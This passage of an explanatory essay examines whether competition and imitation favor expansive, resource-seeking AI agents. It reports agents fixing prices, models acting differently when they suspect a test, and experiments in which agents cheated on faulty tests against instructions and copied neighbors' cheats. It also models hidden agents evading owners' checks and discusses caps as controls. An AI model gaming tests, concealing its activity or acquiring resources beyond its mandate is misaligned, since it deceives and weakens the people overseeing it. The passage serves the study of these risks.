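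These tests mainly reward agents for making money, so an agent that stopped at a comfortable income would get a low score. When Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices in such a test, it was following an instruction to maximize its bank balance. To test restraint, researchers would tell the agent that its owner wanted $500 a month without much bother, then offer it a cheap second machine.

#### Suspecting a test

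Models may behave well in a test because they suspect they are being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that leading models can reason about whether they are being evaluated, and that models can behave differently when they suspect it. They used realistic, low-stakes office tasks partly to reduce this problem. Azarm and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs that the models suspected a test. A model that suspects a test might behave just as well outside one, but researchers can't easily check.

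### Will competition favor expansive AI?

Even if most AI systems are restrained, the few that aren't could become more common. In Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the argument rests on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

- AI systems differ from one another.
- New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy code, data and methods.
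- Some systems spread faster than others.

Hendrycks argues that selfish systems will spread fastest. He calls behavior "selfish" if it helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI "don't get caught breaking the law". The second company's AI can do everything the first one's can, and can also commit profitable crimes. If it makes more money, other companies will copy it.

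How quickly expansive AI agents come to outnumber the rest depends on the size of their growth advantage. Suppose they start as 1 percent of all agents and their numbers grow by 10 percent a month relative to the rest. They would make up half of all agents after about 48 months, and 99 percent after another 48. With an advantage of 1 percent a month, they would need more than 38 years to reach half.

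Selection among firms is usually slow, partly because a firm that does well one year often doesn't keep its advantage. AI agents may differ, since a copy has exactly the same tendencies as the original. But developers would probably replace their models several times in 48 months. Hendrycks replies that some traits would survive because developers reuse data and training methods, though a developer who notices a bad trait can try to remove it from the next model.

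#### People choose what to copy

One reply to Hendrycks is that people decide which AI systems to keep, and they may prefer restrained ones, just as farmers have bred cattle that are calmer than their wild ancestors. An AI that steals from its owner's customers is a liability, and an AI can also spread by being honest and useful.

Hendrycks doubts that people will use this control well. He argues that companies under pressure will give their AI systems more freedom and will stop checking the work after a few months without mistakes. He adds that some systems will spread because they appear useful, even though they aren't. If a careful developer holds back, a less careful one can take its customers. He accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent this.

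This table extends the example above to show how much checking would be needed. The expansive agents still have their 10 percent advantage, but owners find some of them each month and switch them off.

| Months | No checks | Owners remove 5% of expansive agents a month | Owners remove 1 in 11 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 24 | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 48 | 49% | 8% | 1% |
| 96 | 99% | 41% | 1% |

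Removing one in 11 expansive agents each month keeps their share constant, and removing more makes it shrink. Owners can miss some, but they have to keep looking and be willing to give up the extra income.

Whether owners choose restrained AI agents depends on how much of the damage they have to pay for. Suppose an expansive agent earns its owner an extra $10,000 a year but has a 2 percent chance each year of doing $1 million of damage. An owner liable for all the damage can expect to pay an average of $20,000 a year, more than the extra earnings, and will choose a restrained agent. An owner liable for only a tenth of it can expect to pay $2,000 a year, and will choose the expansive one. So human choice can favor restraint or work against it, depending on the law and how well courts enforce it.

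### Imitation can be faster than selection

An AI agent can also become less restrained by copying its neighbors, without anyone replacing it. Vaid's experiments on cheating show how this can happen. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which a correct program would always fail. They could either cheat to pass the test, which their instructions forbade, or stop and report the fault.

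Agents rarely cheated alone and usually cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it, but some cheated without an example. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't told this and saw no earlier work. An owner who rewards growth might similarly lead agents to expand, even if their instructions ask for restraint.

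An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheats in the shared record cheated too. They could still learn from the record how to pass the test. By contrast, seeing a competitor fined would probably discourage companies from copying it.

Cheating spread quickly in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds. This happened without agents winning customers or making copies of themselves, and without the system labeling any work as accepted.

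The habit was less durable than these figures suggest. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. In a separate experiment, after seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. A bad habit that disappears with each new conversation can't build up the way an inherited trait does, unless it enters a shared memory or the data used to train the next model.

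Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When one teammate in a group had cheated and the system had not labeled the work, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. After one warning, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning.

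Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and cheating on a test differs from seeking resources. But an agent that borrows another team's computing budget and finishes its job sets much the same kind of example. Something similar may already have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that apparently picked up bad behavior from one another through a message board. It says the strength of this effect is unclear because the agents that found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

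### What would keep restrained AI in place

An AI's restraint is more likely to last if people control how it is copied. When only an owner or developer can make copies, a tendency to acquire resources doesn't spread by itself, and one decision can retire every copy of a bad model. No government could correct thousands of expansive firms so easily. But this central control is dangerous if the developer makes a mistake, because every copy will share it. And if an AI can copy itself onto rented or stolen computers, its owner no longer controls how common it becomes.

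Whether an AI expands also depends on who receives its earnings. Traders in Blume and Easley's model take over the market by reinvesting, which an AI can't do if its earnings go to someone else. That owner can give the money away if they have enough, but will buy more computers if they want growth.

Paying AI systems, as Thornley and MacAskill suggest, would loosen this control slightly. Ten cents a day is trivial for one agent, but a million agents would together receive $36.5 million a year, which might matter if they pooled it. Thornley and MacAskill expect people to check how the agents spend their money and shut down any that use it suspiciously.

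Owners who choose restrained AI also have to stay in business. A plumber can probably keep using an AI that answers her phone and turns away extra work for as long as she likes. A company that develops advanced AI has less freedom, because it competes for scarce chips with rivals that spend more every year. Restraint may therefore last among many ordinary users of AI but weaken among the few companies that decide what the next models are like.

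Finally, someone has to be able to check the most expansive systems, including those that hide what they are doing. Suppose half of the expansive agents in the earlier example are clumsy and half hide their activity. If owners catch every clumsy agent in the first month and none of the hidden ones, the hidden ones will make up half of all agents after about 55 months. Removing the clumsy agents delays this by only about seven months, and it might lead owners to think the problem is over.

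Limits on what an agent can obtain, such as caps on computing power or spending, work even if no one knows the agent wants to expand, provided it can't get around them. The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's assets limited the bank's growth for seven years, although its managers wanted to grow the whole time.
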